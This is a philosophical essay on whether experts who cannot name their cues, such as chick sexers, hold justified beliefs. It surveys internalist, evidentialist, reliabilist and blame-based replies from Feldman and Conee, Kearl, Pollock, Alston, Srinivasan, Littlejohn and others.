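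The example of the passenger also applies to experts who can't name their cues. A sexer might discover hers by sorting photographs into males and females and comparing the two piles. This would be like the passenger opening her eyes, since it would give the sexer evidence she doesn't have now. But if an interviewer's question reminds a nurse that an infant's skin was grey, the nurse already had that evidence. In practice, as with the interviews of neonatal nurses, it can be hard to tell whether an expert has gained new evidence or remembered evidence she already had.

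A disposition to judge chicks correctly seems more like the passenger's ability to open his eyes than like his memory of the lake. It will give the sexer a belief when she examines the next chick, but until then she has no evidence about that chick. A mentalist could reply that her training put information about males in general into the disposition. But she may be unable to use this information for anything except judging chicks. She couldn't teach it to someone else, for example, or notice that it conflicts with a textbook.

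An expert may also have forgotten her training altogether. Feldman and Conee discuss a similar case from Goldman, in which Sally read in the *New York Times* that broccoli is healthy. She still believes it but can't remember where she learned it. They think her belief is justified, partly because she knows that her memory is generally accurate about such things. They doubt it would be justified if she had no reason to trust her memory and no other support for the belief.

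Goldman then changes the source to the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, and says that Sally's belief that broccoli is healthy is now unjustified. Feldman and Conee disagree. They imagine that she also believes peas are healthy, having read it in the *Times*, and has forgotten both sources. The two beliefs, they argue, are equally reasonable from her present perspective, and it would be absurd for her to give up only one. They conclude that she is justified in both, but that she is right about broccoli only by luck and so doesn't know it is healthy.

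An expert with no memory of her training could similarly be justified if she knew that she was usually careful about whom she learned from. But people have much more experience checking remembered facts than checking a knack for telling chicks apart, so Sally's reason for trusting her memory is probably stronger. This reply also makes the quality of the forgotten training irrelevant, so a chick sexer who unknowingly learned from a fraud would be just as justified as one who learned from a master.

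### Is competence just more evidence?

Kearl (2023) argues in *Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence* that evidence can't explain everything that skill contributes to justification. In the paper's example, Ed is an expert on birds and Neil is a novice. They hear the same song, and both recognize that it sounds like a predatory bird. Neil concludes that it is one, while Ed concludes only that it is either a predatory bird or another bird imitating one. Neil's inference is reasonable because he has never thought about mimics, and Ed's greater skill justifies his more cautious conclusion.

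Evidentialists say that evidence alone determines which inferences a person is justified in making, so they must say that Ed has evidence Neil lacks, presumably that a song like this comes from either a predator or a mimic. This linking evidence connects what Ed hears to what he concludes. Kearl agrees that a good deal of learned expertise could consist of linking evidence. For a chick sexer, it might be that chicks with round beads are male.

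But not every competence can work this way. Ed learned about birdsong partly by generalizing from songs he had heard, and he didn't use some earlier reasoning ability to learn how to generalize. Kearl calls abilities like generalizing basic competences. Inference to the best explanation may be another.

Kearl tests whether a basic competence could consist of evidence by imagining three people who know that an urn contains 100 balls. Each sees 99 drawn, all black, and concludes that the last is black too.

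- Larry has thought about it and justifiably believes that the 99 draws make it probable that the last ball is black.
- Moe's most trusted colleagues have told him that the draws don't make this probable. They are wrong, but he believes them. He draws the conclusion anyway.
- Curly agrees with Larry that the draws make the conclusion probable. But trusted colleagues have persuaded him that the draws and this belief *together* don't make it probable.

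Some evidentialists think that all evidence consists of propositions, such as the proposition that 99 balls were black. Competence at induction would then consist of further propositions linking the draws to the conclusion. Moe has rejected the linking proposition, so he would count as incompetent and have nothing to support his inference. Kearl disagrees, and thinks Moe responds correctly to what he has seen, even though his beliefs conflict and he therefore isn't perfectly rational. Kearl compares him to Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery despite believing that morality requires him to turn Jim in.

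Curly raises a different problem. If Larry's linking belief is enough to justify his inference, then Curly is justified too, and his doubt about the next link makes no difference. If that doubt does matter, competence seems to require the next link as well, and then another after it. Lewis Carroll described a similar regress in an 1895 story, in which a tortoise accepts a premise and that it implies a conclusion, but won't accept the conclusion. Achilles keeps adding premises saying that the conclusion follows, but the tortoise still won't accept it. At some point a person has to make the inference rather than add another premise.

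I find the regress more convincing than the verdict on Moe, which depends on what his colleagues told him. Suppose that at the start every possible number of black balls, from 0 to 100, was equally likely. After 99 black draws, either all 100 balls are black or there is one ball of another colour that happened to be left until last. If there is such a ball, the chance of its being left until last is only 1 in 100, so

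$$P(\text{last ball is black}) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1}{100}} = \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.99.$$

But if someone tossed a fair coin for each ball to decide whether it would be black, the chance that the last ball is black is 50%, however many black balls have come out. If Moe's colleagues told him about coin tosses and he believed them, he would deserve little credit for ignoring what they said, though 99 black balls in a row would be a good reason to doubt them. The regress doesn't depend on these details.

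Other evidentialists, including Feldman and Conee as Kearl reads them, count all of a person's mental states as evidence, including skills that aren't propositions. This avoids the regress because a skill isn't another premise. Kearl objects that a skill doesn't do what evidence does, which is to make a conclusion more or less likely, affect how firmly we should hold it, or give us a basis for believing it. Moe's ability to reason inductively enables him to draw a justified conclusion about the last ball from the other 99, but it doesn't make that ball any likelier to be black. A supply of oxygen to his brain, which nobody would call evidence, also enables him to draw that conclusion.

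Kearl's alternative, "inferential dogmatism", holds that a person who has good observations and a basic competence for reasoning from them is justified in making the inference unless something defeats it, even if she has no evidence that the observations support the conclusion. Her exercise of her knowledge of how to infer justifies the inference. Larry, Moe and Curly therefore all have some initial justification, and Larry has additional support from his linking belief. Kearl regards the theory as a form of mentalism because basic competences are plausibly mental.

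Kearl's theory doesn't settle whether the naive expert is justified, because chick sexing isn't a basic competence but a skill she learned from examples. If she still believes that chicks that look a certain way are male, and has good reason to, evidentialists can explain her justification. If only a habit remains, we would have to extend the theory to learned skills and distinguish a sexer who knows how to recognize males from one whose teacher gave him an equally automatic but useless habit. The obvious difference is reliability, but a mentalist can't base the distinction on reliability if the two sexers could be mentally alike. A theory that did would be close to virtue reliabilism.

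### Must the expert see why her evidence supports her belief?

Alston had already argued that internalists risk asking for too much. Some of them say that we have a duty to regulate our beliefs, and so must have access to whatever justifies them. According to Feldman and Conee, Alston replied that this argument also requires us to be able to tell what our evidence supports, because someone who knows what she is experiencing but can't tell which beliefs it justifies can't regulate her beliefs properly. Alston thought that few people could meet this further requirement and concluded that the argument must be unsound.

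A chick sexer who sees a round bead but doesn't know what it indicates would fail the requirement. Adding further access requirements may also lead to a regress like Curly's. Alston gives the clearest version when he discusses the view that only what a person is actually aware of can justify her. Suppose condition C seems to be enough to justify a belief. On this view she must also be aware that C holds, which gives a larger condition, C1. She must then be aware of C1 too, and so on, so nobody could ever finish saying what is enough to justify her.

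Feldman and Conee respond by rejecting the argument from duty. On their view, having the right evidence is enough. A person is justified partly because her evidence supports her belief, but she doesn't have to think about that fact.

They do accept that an expert often needs information connecting what she sees to what she believes. But this information can be about birds, for example that woodpeckers look like that, and needn't be about justification. Very simple inferences may not require even this. For instance, someone who is justified in believing that it is cold and wet may need nothing more to be justified in believing that it is wet.

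Logical relations are a particular problem for access internalists. Goldman points out in *The Internalist Conception of Justification* that people can't generally tell whether one proposition implies another. If a rule of reasoning can depend only on what people can always tell, it can't be "Believe whatever follows from what you are justified in believing." The teaching assistant can see what follows in a homework problem, but she would miss many consequences in advanced mathematics. Goldman also argues that it would be circular to say a rule is right only if we are justified in believing it is the best one, because the rules are supposed to explain what justification is.

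Alston still thinks justification requires some access. If correct beliefs about the stock market seemed to pop into someone's head out of nowhere, most of us would deny they were justified. But Alston thinks we can be justified in recognizing people by cues we can't specify, and he rejects any requirement strict enough to rule that out. This moderate position fits the naive expert well, since she is aware of how the chick looks even though she can't pick out the features that matter. The blank expert is more like the person with beliefs about the stock market.

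### Rules the expert follows without consulting them

Pollock (1987), in *Epistemic Norms*, avoids a regress by treating the rules of reasoning as know-how. If we had to consult a rule before forming any belief, we would first need justified beliefs about what the rule was and whether it applied, and we would need other rules to form those beliefs, and so on. Pollock compares reasoning to riding a bicycle. A beginner may have to remember to turn the handlebars right when the bicycle leans right. Later she does it automatically, but the rule still guides her.

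On this account, a belief is justified if and only if the person holds it in accordance with the norms that guide her reasoning. These norms may be innate or learned, and she needn't be able to state them. A touch typist may have to imagine typing "w" to realize that she uses her left ring finger for it. Pollock thinks philosophers discover the norms of reasoning similarly, by imagining situations and noticing what they would conclude. So we can often tell that a belief is justified without being able to tell why.

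Pollock presents this as a defence of internalism, though it also sounds like a good description of a virtuoso expert. He argues that we can follow a norm only by responding to something that our "automatic processing systems" can detect. A cyclist's brain can't directly detect that the bicycle is leaning, but it can respond to sensations from her inner ear or to her belief that it is leaning. The brain also can't directly detect whether a way of reasoning is reliable, so Pollock concludes that nobody could follow a norm that permits inferences only when they are *in fact* reliable. He regards this as a decisive objection to reliabilism.

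Reliabilists needn't accept this. Jacobson (1997), in *Externalism and action-guiding epistemic norms*, replies that some externalists aren't trying to guide anyone's reasoning, and that Pollock gives no good reason to think guiding norms must be internalist. Lopes (2013), in *John Pollock, Externalismo Epistêmico, e a Naturalização da Justificação*, also denies that Pollock's arguments give his theory an advantage over process reliabilism.

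In *Pollockian Quasi-Internalism*, Plantinga (1993) goes further and calls Pollock an internalist in name only. Pollock requires only that the relevant conditions be accessible to a system in the person's brain, not that they be accessible to the person. The temperature of a room is accessible to a thermostat in the same sense. Even a thoroughgoing externalist could agree that we form beliefs using such systems.

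This criticism is especially serious for the blank expert. Some system in her brain must be detecting the cue, or she wouldn't be reliable, so she has all the access that Pollock requires. He can therefore accept that she is justified and still call himself an internalist, but only because he doesn't require her to be able to find anything by reflection, a requirement many internalists wanted.

It also isn't clear that Pollock's theory supports the naive expert. Pollock says that if you discovered your visions reliably predicted the future, you could start relying on them without changing your norms, because ordinary induction would already permit it. An informed expert can rely on her eye for the same reason. A naive expert hasn't discovered that her eye is reliable, so Pollock would have to treat her trained habit as one of her epistemic norms.

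It would be awkward for Pollock to say that a chick sexer's training gives her new norms for judging that a chick is male, because he thinks that our norms determine what concepts we have. He says this to avoid relativism, since it means that two people can never have conflicting norms for the same concept. But it also means that a chick sexer with new norms would have a different concept of being male than a novice has, so the two could never really disagree about a chick's sex.

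Plantinga objects to this view of concepts with the example of Paul, who has a brain lesion. Whenever Paul hears something that sounds like a church bell, the lesion makes him believe that it is orange. Pollock has to say that Paul has a different concept of orange, but Plantinga thinks Paul has the same concept as everyone else and is using it badly. Even if a bell happens to be orange, Paul doesn't know that it is, though he has followed his own norms perfectly. A chick sexer with a useless habit might follow her norms just as faithfully as a virtuoso expert. The natural explanation of why the virtuoso's norms are better is that they usually lead her to the truth, but that explanation is reliabilist.

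## Does the distinction between subjective and objective blame answer the objection?

An internalist can agree that a virtuoso's trained eye is better than a useless habit because it usually leads her to the truth, but deny that this reliability justifies her belief. One way is to distinguish two kinds of blame. Objective blame is criticism of a belief or performance for missing a standard, whether or not the person could tell. Subjective blame is criticism of a person for how she handled the matter given her own perspective. The distinction helps explain why we are reluctant to criticize a virtuoso, but it doesn't show that her belief is unjustified, because a naive expert may deserve neither kind of blame.

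### The reply step by step

1. We hesitate to criticize the expert's belief that the chick is male.
2. Externalists take this as a sign that the belief is justified.
3. But we may hesitate simply because her judgments are so accurate.
4. Accuracy protects her only from objective blame.
5. Justification depends on whether she deserves subjective blame.
6. So our hesitation doesn't show that her belief is justified.

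Suppose an accountant adds up figures carelessly, and software he knows nothing about corrects all his mistakes. His accounts are correct, but his manager can still fault the way he works. Similarly, the internalist wants to say that the expert's excellent results don't show she was right to trust herself.

The argument depends mainly on step 5, which externalists reject. The comparison with the accountant is also unfair to the expert in one respect, because he could see that he was being careless, while she looks closely at each chick and tries to get it right.

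### Alston's host and Goldman's two kinds of justification

Alston's *Concepts of Epistemic Justification* (1985) draws a finer version of the distinction, using a host who ought to make a guest feel welcome. The host fulfils this obligation objectively if the guest does feel welcome, and subjectively if he does what he believes will achieve this. On a "cognitive" version, he must do what he is *justified* in believing will achieve it, and on a "motivational" version, he must act in order to make the guest feel welcome. A host who was only amusing himself would fail the motivational version even if the guest felt welcome.

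Alston then applies this to belief, assuming that our only intellectual duty is to believe on adequate evidence. Someone is objectively justified if her evidence is adequate, subjectively justified if she believes it is, and cognitively justified if she is justified in believing it is. He dismisses the subjective version because people can be quite wrong about how good their evidence is. He thinks the cognitive version best captures freedom from blame.

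An internalist should follow Alston here. A conceited beginner who is certain that he is excellent at sexing chicks is doing well from his own point of view, but we can still criticize him. So "her own perspective" has to mean what the expert has good reason to think, not whatever she happens to think. But then we need the idea of justification to say who deserves subjective blame, so we can't use blame to explain justification.

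Richard Feldman also compared subjective and objective justification in a 1988 article on ethics and epistemology, and Goldman made a similar distinction that year. Lecture notes from UC Davis describe Goldman's example of someone who uses a bad method that everyone in his culture approves of. He has no scientific training and couldn't be expected to find the method's flaws. Goldman thinks we are tempted to call his belief justified because he is blameless. Goldman calls this weak justification, and reserves strong justification for beliefs formed by methods that really are adequate.

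*Riggs on strong justification* discusses an argument that the ideal of justification as a good guide to truth conflicts with the ideal of justification as responsible belief. According to Riggs, justification can't meet both. An internalist who makes the reply about blame can agree, and choose responsibility.

But Goldman also claims that anyone who holds a well-formed belief is blameless. If so, a naive expert whose belief is well formed has both kinds of justification, and the internalist gains nothing by distinguishing them.

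### Four cases

Two more characters make the distinction easier to assess. The first is an expert with a long record of success. Her instructor, whom she has every reason to trust, tells her that a test shows she has lost her skill, but the instructor has confused her results with someone else's. She ignores the news and goes on sexing chicks as accurately as ever. The second is a novice who carefully follows an official manual in which the printer has swapped the captions "male" and "female". He has no reason to suspect the error, and he gets nearly every chick wrong.

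The standard for objective blame in the table is accuracy.

| | Reliable? | Objective blame? | Subjective blame? | Access internalism | Reliabilism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed expert | Yes | No | No | Justified | Justified |
| Naive expert | Yes | No | None that is obvious | Justified only if something she can find by reflection supports her belief | Justified |
| Expert wrongly told her skill has gone | Yes | No | Yes, for ignoring good evidence | Not justified | Justified on the simplest version, but not with Goldman's condition about defeaters |
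| Careful novice with a faulty manual | No | Yes | No | Justified | Not justified |

The misinformed expert, who is accurate but stubborn, and the novice, who is careful but inaccurate, show that the two kinds of blame are different. Internalists can explain both cases simply by saying that people should respond sensibly to the information they have. Reliabilists need a special condition to explain what is wrong with the expert's belief, and they must call the novice's belief unjustified even though he did everything we could ask of him.

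However, the objection to internalism is about the naive expert, and it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

### What should the naive expert have done differently?

According to BonJour, whom Srinivasan quotes, we have a duty to reflect critically on our beliefs, and shouldn't believe things that, as far as we know, we have no reliable way of finding out. Suppose the naive expert does reflect. She has no record to consult, but the chick looks male to her and she has no reason to distrust that impression. She also knows that people can recognize faces and voices without being able to say how. It isn't clear that she should stop believing the chick is male.

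Perhaps she should have tested herself by keeping a few chicks until their feathers grew and then checking her judgments. If this would have been easy and a farmer was relying on her, it seems fair to criticize her for failing to investigate. But that criticism leaves open what she should believe about the chick in her hand, given the information she has. We can also change the story so that the chicks are taken away within the hour and she never has a chance to check.

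A blank expert is easier to criticize. She is confident that a chick is male although it looks exactly like the females, and she ought to find that odd. If she ignores the oddity, she may deserve subjective blame. But then, like Norman on Schwarz's account, she has some reason to distrust her belief, and a reliabilist can treat that reason as a defeater.

Goldman says that a theory like his reliabilism assesses beliefs people have already formed and isn't a rule for deciding what to believe, so the naive expert can't use it to decide whether to trust her eye. She still has to make that decision. If it is sensible for her to trust her eye, internalists should count her as justified. If it isn't, they need to explain why the way the chick looks is not a good reason for her belief.

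So the reply faces a dilemma. If freedom from subjective blame is enough for justification, the naive expert seems to be justified, which is the first premise of the objection. If justification takes more, the internalist has to say what else the expert needs, and this doesn't follow from the distinction between kinds of blame.

### Does blame require control over belief?

Alston raises the further problem that we don't seem to choose our beliefs. If you see a car coming down the street, you can't decide to believe that the street is empty. A general with too little information may appear to choose a belief about where the enemy is, but Alston thinks the general only decides to act as if the enemy were there.

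*Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), a handout for a Harvard seminar, sets out the kinds of control that Alston distinguished. We can raise an arm directly, open a door immediately by doing something else, such as pushing it, and lower our weight only by doing many things over a long period. Alston argues that we don't have enough of any of these kinds of control over our beliefs for ideas of duty to apply to them generally.

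We can still influence our beliefs, for example by looking for more evidence or learning to be more critical of gossip. In the 1985 paper, Alston therefore considers treating blame for beliefs like blame for being overweight. Someone is to blame for being overweight only if he wouldn't be overweight had he done what he should. Similarly, a person might be to blame for a belief only if she wouldn't hold it had she taken proper care of her habits or looked for contrary evidence.

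Surprisingly, this account implies that two people can be equally negligent and yet only one be to blame for his belief. Suppose a virtuoso chick sexer and a hopeless one both should have tested themselves, and neither did. If the hopeless one had done the test, he would have discovered his mistakes and stopped trusting his eye. The virtuoso would have discovered that she was nearly always right, and would still believe that this chick is male. So only the hopeless sexer is to blame for his belief. The difference between them is their reliability, which is the very factor the internalist wanted to exclude.

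Alston rejects this account for another reason. People can do everything we could reasonably expect of them and still believe things on "outrageously inadequate grounds". Someone who grew up in an isolated tribe may never have had cause to question its traditions, even though they may be a very poor guide to the distant past. A student who can't follow abstract arguments may read Locke and honestly conclude that, in Locke's view, everything is a matter of opinion. Neither is to blame, but Alston doesn't think their beliefs are justified.

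Alston's solution is to separate justification from duty. We can say that someone has a splendid constitution without implying that she has fulfilled any obligations. Likewise, we can say that it is good, with regard to truth, that someone holds a belief as she does. For Alston, this means that she believes it on adequate grounds, which make it likely to be true.

Not everyone accepts the argument from control. The Harvard handout points out that if we can have a duty only to do what we can choose to do, it is tempting to say the same about reasons, which would lead to the absurd result that nobody has any reason to believe anything. Feldman (2008), in *Modest deontologism in epistemology*, argues that some ordinary evaluations of beliefs are appropriate even though we lack this kind of control, and that they are enough to make some claims about epistemic duty true. Salmieri and Bayer (2013),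 in *How We Choose Our Beliefs*, say that we choose our beliefs and that Alston misunderstands what choosing them would involve. Nottelmann (2013) is more sympathetic to Alston's conclusion, arguing that defining justification in terms of blameless belief doesn't solve the problems with defining it in terms of duty.

Internalists don't have to win this argument, because they don't have to base internalism on duty. Feldman and Conee, for example, base it on evidence. They can say that the naive expert is blameless and then ask whether her evidence supports her belief. This reply is better than the one about blame, but to assess it we have to return to how the chick looks and what the expert's training left in her mind.

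### Does blamelessness only excuse?

Externalists can also turn the distinction against internalists. In the 1950s the philosopher J. L. Austin urged colleagues to distinguish justifications from excuses. In Srinivasan's example, a driver who backs carefully out of a drive and runs over a neighbour's dog has an excuse, but wasn't justified in killing the dog. An externalist can likewise say that the care taken by the novice with the faulty manual excuses his beliefs about the chicks without justifying them. On this view Vicki, whose experiences come from a computer, would also have only an excuse.

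Srinivasan supports this with the case of Radha, who lives in rural India and whose husband regularly beats her. He says it is her fault for not being obedient or caring enough. Her parents, elders and friends agree, and she has never heard anyone say otherwise. After thinking hard about it, she believes she deserves the beatings. Srinivasan thinks Radha's belief is obviously excusable. We would probably believe the same in her place. But her belief comes from a patriarchal illusion that cuts her off from the moral facts, so Srinivasan denies that it is justified.

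Radha is the reverse of Nour, who correctly senses her host's racism but can't say how she does it. If we considered only what each could find on reflection, we might judge Radha more favorably than Nour.

The case for calling Radha's belief unjustified is strong, but our reaction may have more than one source. Srinivasan also imagines a woman whose friends, instincts and careful reasoning all lead her to believe, wrongly, that she deserves the last slice of cake, and suspects that internalists would call this woman's belief justified much more readily than Radha's. Srinivasan takes this to show that oppression affects our judgment about what matters for justification. An internalist could say instead that we are very reluctant to call Radha's belief justified because doing so sounds like approving of the beatings. An internalist could also question whether Radha's evidence is so one-sided,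 since her humiliation might give her some reason to doubt that she deserves the beatings.

Reliability doesn't always capture what is wrong with such beliefs either. Suppose a man believes his wife is submissive, and she is, because he treats her as if she should be. A reliabilist may have to count his belief as justified. Srinivasan is inclined to accept this, and says it is part of what makes oppression so troubling.

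Many internalists reply that the deceived person isn't like someone with an ordinary excuse. They say we excuse people whose strange beliefs come from being drugged or brainwashed, but Vicki reasons perfectly well. Littlejohn answers in *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses* that this overlooks the difference between an excuse and an exemption, which goes back to P. F. Strawson. A brainwashed person has an exemption, because we can't hold her responsible for her beliefs. Someone with an excuse is capable of thinking properly, and so has to show that she did.

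In an example from Bernard Williams, a man mixes petrol with tonic, having every reason to think that the petrol is gin. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath say that if we asked him why, he would reply that it was the perfectly rational thing to do, and they count this reply as a justification and not just an excuse. Littlejohn disagrees. The man would have had no excuse if he had smelled petrol and carried on. He has an excuse because he acted reasonably, so acting reasonably can't show that he also has a justification.

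Littlejohn also argues that someone can respond rationally to her evidence and still do what she shouldn't. Suppose you promised to meet a friend at noon, but have excellent evidence that you said one o'clock. It is rational to stay at home at noon, but if that justified you in staying, you would be justified in doing something you had a duty not to do. Littlejohn concludes that you have only an excuse. To avoid this conclusion, we would have to say that a duty applies only when nobody could rationally be mistaken about whether it does. But people can have misleading evidence about almost anything, perhaps even their own pains and beliefs.

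Cohen replies that "rational" and "justified" mean almost the same thing, so someone who believes rationally is justified. Cohen can accept that our duties to act depend on facts we can't know, but insist that the justification of belief does not. The promise example would show that justified beliefs must meet an external standard only if duties to act were connected to the justification of belief.

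Littlejohn tries to provide one in *Objectivism and Subjectivism in Epistemology*. Suppose you sentence Agnes for a crime she didn't commit, because of excellent but misleading evidence. When you find out, you owe her more than you owe the victims of other people's mistakes. Littlejohn takes this to show that you wronged her, even though you weren't to blame. The argument then runs:

1. You were wrong to sentence Agnes.
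2. If you are justified in believing that you should do something, it isn't wrong to do it.
3. So you weren't justified in believing that you should sentence her.

The obvious response is to deny the second premise. A judge could be justified in believing that she should sentence someone and still be wrong to sentence him, because her justification depends on her evidence, while the wrongness of the act depends on the facts. Littlejohn thinks this separates belief and action too sharply. But if we have to choose, it seems less strange that justified beliefs sometimes lead people to do wrong than that the judge's beliefs about the case were unjustified.

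Littlejohn himself holds that a belief is justified only if it is knowledge. Timothy Williamson also takes knowledge to be the standard. In *Epistemic Blame and the New Evil Demon Problem*, Ballarini explains that externalists of this kind can add a secondary standard: doing what someone who generally meets the main standard would do. The novice violates the main standard because his beliefs are false, but he meets the secondary one because someone whose beliefs are usually knowledge would also trust an official manual.

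On this account, a naive expert who knows that the chick is male is justified and needs no excuse. But many internalists deny that she knows it, or say that she knows it without being justified. The distinction between justification and excuse won't persuade them, because although it weakens the claim that being blameless is enough for justification, it doesn't show that being reliable is enough.

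### Unreasonable knowledge

The expert who ignores her instructor is in the opposite position to the novice. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has discussed similar people, who ignore misleading evidence that their way of forming a belief is unreliable. According to Srinivasan, Lasonen-Aarnio holds that such a person can still know what she knew before, and calls this "unreasonable knowledge". The expert's eyes are as good as ever, so on this view she still knows that the chick is male, even though we can criticize her for being unreasonable.

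This gives externalists a simpler theory, because they no longer need a condition about defeaters, but most of them keep one. Srinivasan holds that Charles, who dismisses the Master's assurances about his college, may deserve some blame for being dogmatic but still has a justified belief.

If the misinformed expert has unreasonable knowledge, we need to explain why she is unreasonable. *What is epistemic blame?* (Brown 2018) reports a suggestion by Lasonen-Aarnio and others that people are blameworthy for beliefs that come from bad habits of thought. The expert was right this time, but someone who makes a habit of dismissing trusted instructors will often go wrong.

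Brown objects that two people can have the same bad habit without deserving the same blame. Suppose they both fall for an attractive but fallacious argument. One has learned to avoid this fallacy and can spot it, while the other has never heard of it and couldn't see the mistake for herself. It would be unfair to be angry with the second person, even though her habit is just as bad.

In Brown's example, both people's beliefs violate the rule that we should believe what our evidence supports, so an internalist may well call both beliefs unjustified. But only one of the two people is blameworthy. Internalists therefore also need the category of unjustified but blameless belief, and shouldn't object to externalists just for using it.

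### Three replies to the appeal to excuses

Externalists often present the difference between a justified belief and a blameless one as familiar from ethics. Ballarini questions this by considering three ways to separate moral justification from moral blamelessness: by when resentment and similar attitudes are appropriate, by the difference between acting wrongly and wronging *someone*, and by how people respond to reasons. She argues that none of them gives externalists an obvious way to explain our reaction to deceived people like Vicki. So externalists can't simply take the distinction from ethics, though they may be able to defend it in some other way.

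If a chick sexer forms a careless belief about a chick and tells nobody, it is hard to say whom she has wronged.

Boult, in *Knowledge and Attributability*, thinks the argument about excuses has reached an impasse. Ed looks at a clock that he knows is very reliable, but it stopped exactly 24 hours ago. He correctly believes that it is eight o'clock but doesn't know it. Philosophers who think we should believe only what we know say Ed has broken this rule but has an excuse. Their critics say he doesn't need one, because he has done nothing wrong. Neither side can easily persuade the other, since each is just reporting an intuition about the case.

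Boult suggests asking whether what the rule forbids is attributable to Ed. Attributability is a weaker kind of responsibility than blameworthiness, because we can hold someone responsible for something without thinking that he deserves blame. Boult argues that when Ed believes something he doesn't know, this isn't attributable to him, which gives us some reason to doubt that there is any such rule. An excuse doesn't answer this point, because it explains only why we shouldn't blame Ed.

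The same argument would help the novice, whose errors seem attributable to the printer, but it doesn't count against the naive expert. If we find it natural to credit her for her accurate judgments, we seem to be treating them as attributable to her, even though she can't explain them.

In *Rescuing a Traditional Argument for Internalism*, McAllister tries to restore the connection between justification and blamelessness. On McAllister's reading, Descartes and Locke thought that anyone who forms her beliefs carefully enough can guarantee that they are justified, even if a demon is deceiving her. Externalism rules out this guarantee, since no amount of care will make a brain in a vat reliable. So if such a guarantee is possible, internalism must be true.

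The usual objection is that internalism can't offer it either, because people are sometimes wrong about their own minds. McAllister answers by developing Pollock's idea that we can follow rules without consulting them. When an experienced driver sees brake lights ahead, she brakes without first noticing that she is having an experience of them. Her experience is still her reason for braking, not just the cause. In the same way, someone with the right dispositions could always respond properly to her mental states without having to know what they are.

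For McAllister, the states that justify a belief must be able to cause it directly, and must appear in an ordinary psychological explanation of what the person thinks. States that belong only to the brain's underlying processing don't qualify. This avoids Plantinga's complaint that, on Pollock's view, a person has access to a cue only as a thermostat has access to the temperature. It also suggests different verdicts on the naive and blank experts. We can explain the naive expert's belief by saying that the chick looked male to her. To explain the blank expert's belief, we would have to cite processing she knows nothing about, and that processing doesn't seem to qualify as her reason.

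However, McAllister's theory is a kind of mentalism and doesn't require the expert to be able to find her reasons by reflection, so it doesn't defend access internalism against the virtuoso objection. Many philosophers will also doubt that justification should come with a guarantee, especially if they agree with Srinivasan about Radha.

### Is there such a thing as epistemic blame?

All these arguments assume that we sometimes blame people for breaking epistemic rules, apart from any harm they do. Brown defends this with BonJour's example of Maud, a reliable clairvoyant who believes that the President is in New York. The television is showing apparently live pictures of him in Washington, and Maud knows the scientific evidence against clairvoyance, but she dismisses both. Her friends might well get angry and ask how she can be so stupid. Yet she doesn't seem to have done anything *morally*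 wrong, and it would be strange to punish her or demand an apology.

For Brown, to blame Maud is to think she has believed badly and to wish she hadn't, in a way that leads us to do things such as rebuke her or ask for her reasons. *Epistemic Blame*, a survey of the debate, describes other accounts. Some philosophers identify epistemic blame with feelings like resentment or indignation, but these often seem too strong for a mistake in reasoning. Boult thinks we blame people by changing our relationship with them, typically by trusting them less.

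The sceptics include Benjamin Matheson and Per-Erik Milam, who argue that only moral blame is ever justified. If you ask a football fan why he blames a player for missing a goal, he may mention the player's huge salary or lack of practice, both of which are moral complaints. When nothing important depends on a failure, it is harder to feel that anyone deserves blame. Tim Smartt goes further and denies that there is a distinctively epistemic kind of blame. Most mistakes in reasoning don't make us angry, and Smartt thinks we can explain the exceptions without appealing to epistemic blame.

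Piovarchy, in *Scepticism About Epistemic Blame Scepticism*, replies that people aren't usually good at explaining what justifies their blame. The player apologizes for missing the goal, not for a moral offence. Piovarchy also imagines philosophers who think only non-moral blame is justified. They could point out that murderers often reason badly, and insist that we really blame them for that. We wouldn't be convinced, so we shouldn't be too convinced when sceptics find something moral in every case of epistemic blame. As for our lack of anger, we also ignore plenty of moral wrongs that don't matter much to us.

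Piovarchy shows that the sceptics haven't proved their case, but the examples still leave room for doubt. Maud's friends may be angry partly because she won't listen to them. It is much harder to imagine anyone getting angry with a naive chick sexer who looks carefully and gets the answer right.

If the sceptics are right, an internalist can restate the reply without mentioning blame. She can say that we should judge the expert's accuracy separately from how well the expert has responded to the information available to her. But we would still need to know what is wrong with the naive expert's response.

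Heil (2025), in *Trust Reductions, Epistemic Blame, and Preventative Measures*, questions Boult's link between blame and trust. In one example, Amari learns that her colleague Stephen consults a fortune-teller before buying shares and decides to ignore his financial advice. Boult would say she is blaming him. But we also lose trust in people who aren't to blame. In a case Heil takes from Greco, an elderly woman with dementia sends money to a swindler who claims to be a Nigerian prince. Her child may be less willing to rely on her judgment about investments, but won't blame her for the mistake.

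Heil compares this loss of trust to measures that courts use to prevent harm rather than to punish. Under German law, for example, a court can send someone to a psychiatric hospital because he is dangerous, even if his illness means he isn't responsible for what he did. In the same way, we stop trusting unreliable people so that they don't spread false beliefs, whether or not they are at fault.

If Heil is right, our willingness to rely on an expert is also poor evidence about whether she deserves subjective blame. A hatchery owner who knew the facts would keep the naive expert and stop using the novice with the faulty manual, however carefully he had followed it. The owner might even keep the expert who ignored her instructor, while thinking it was foolish of her to ignore the instructor.
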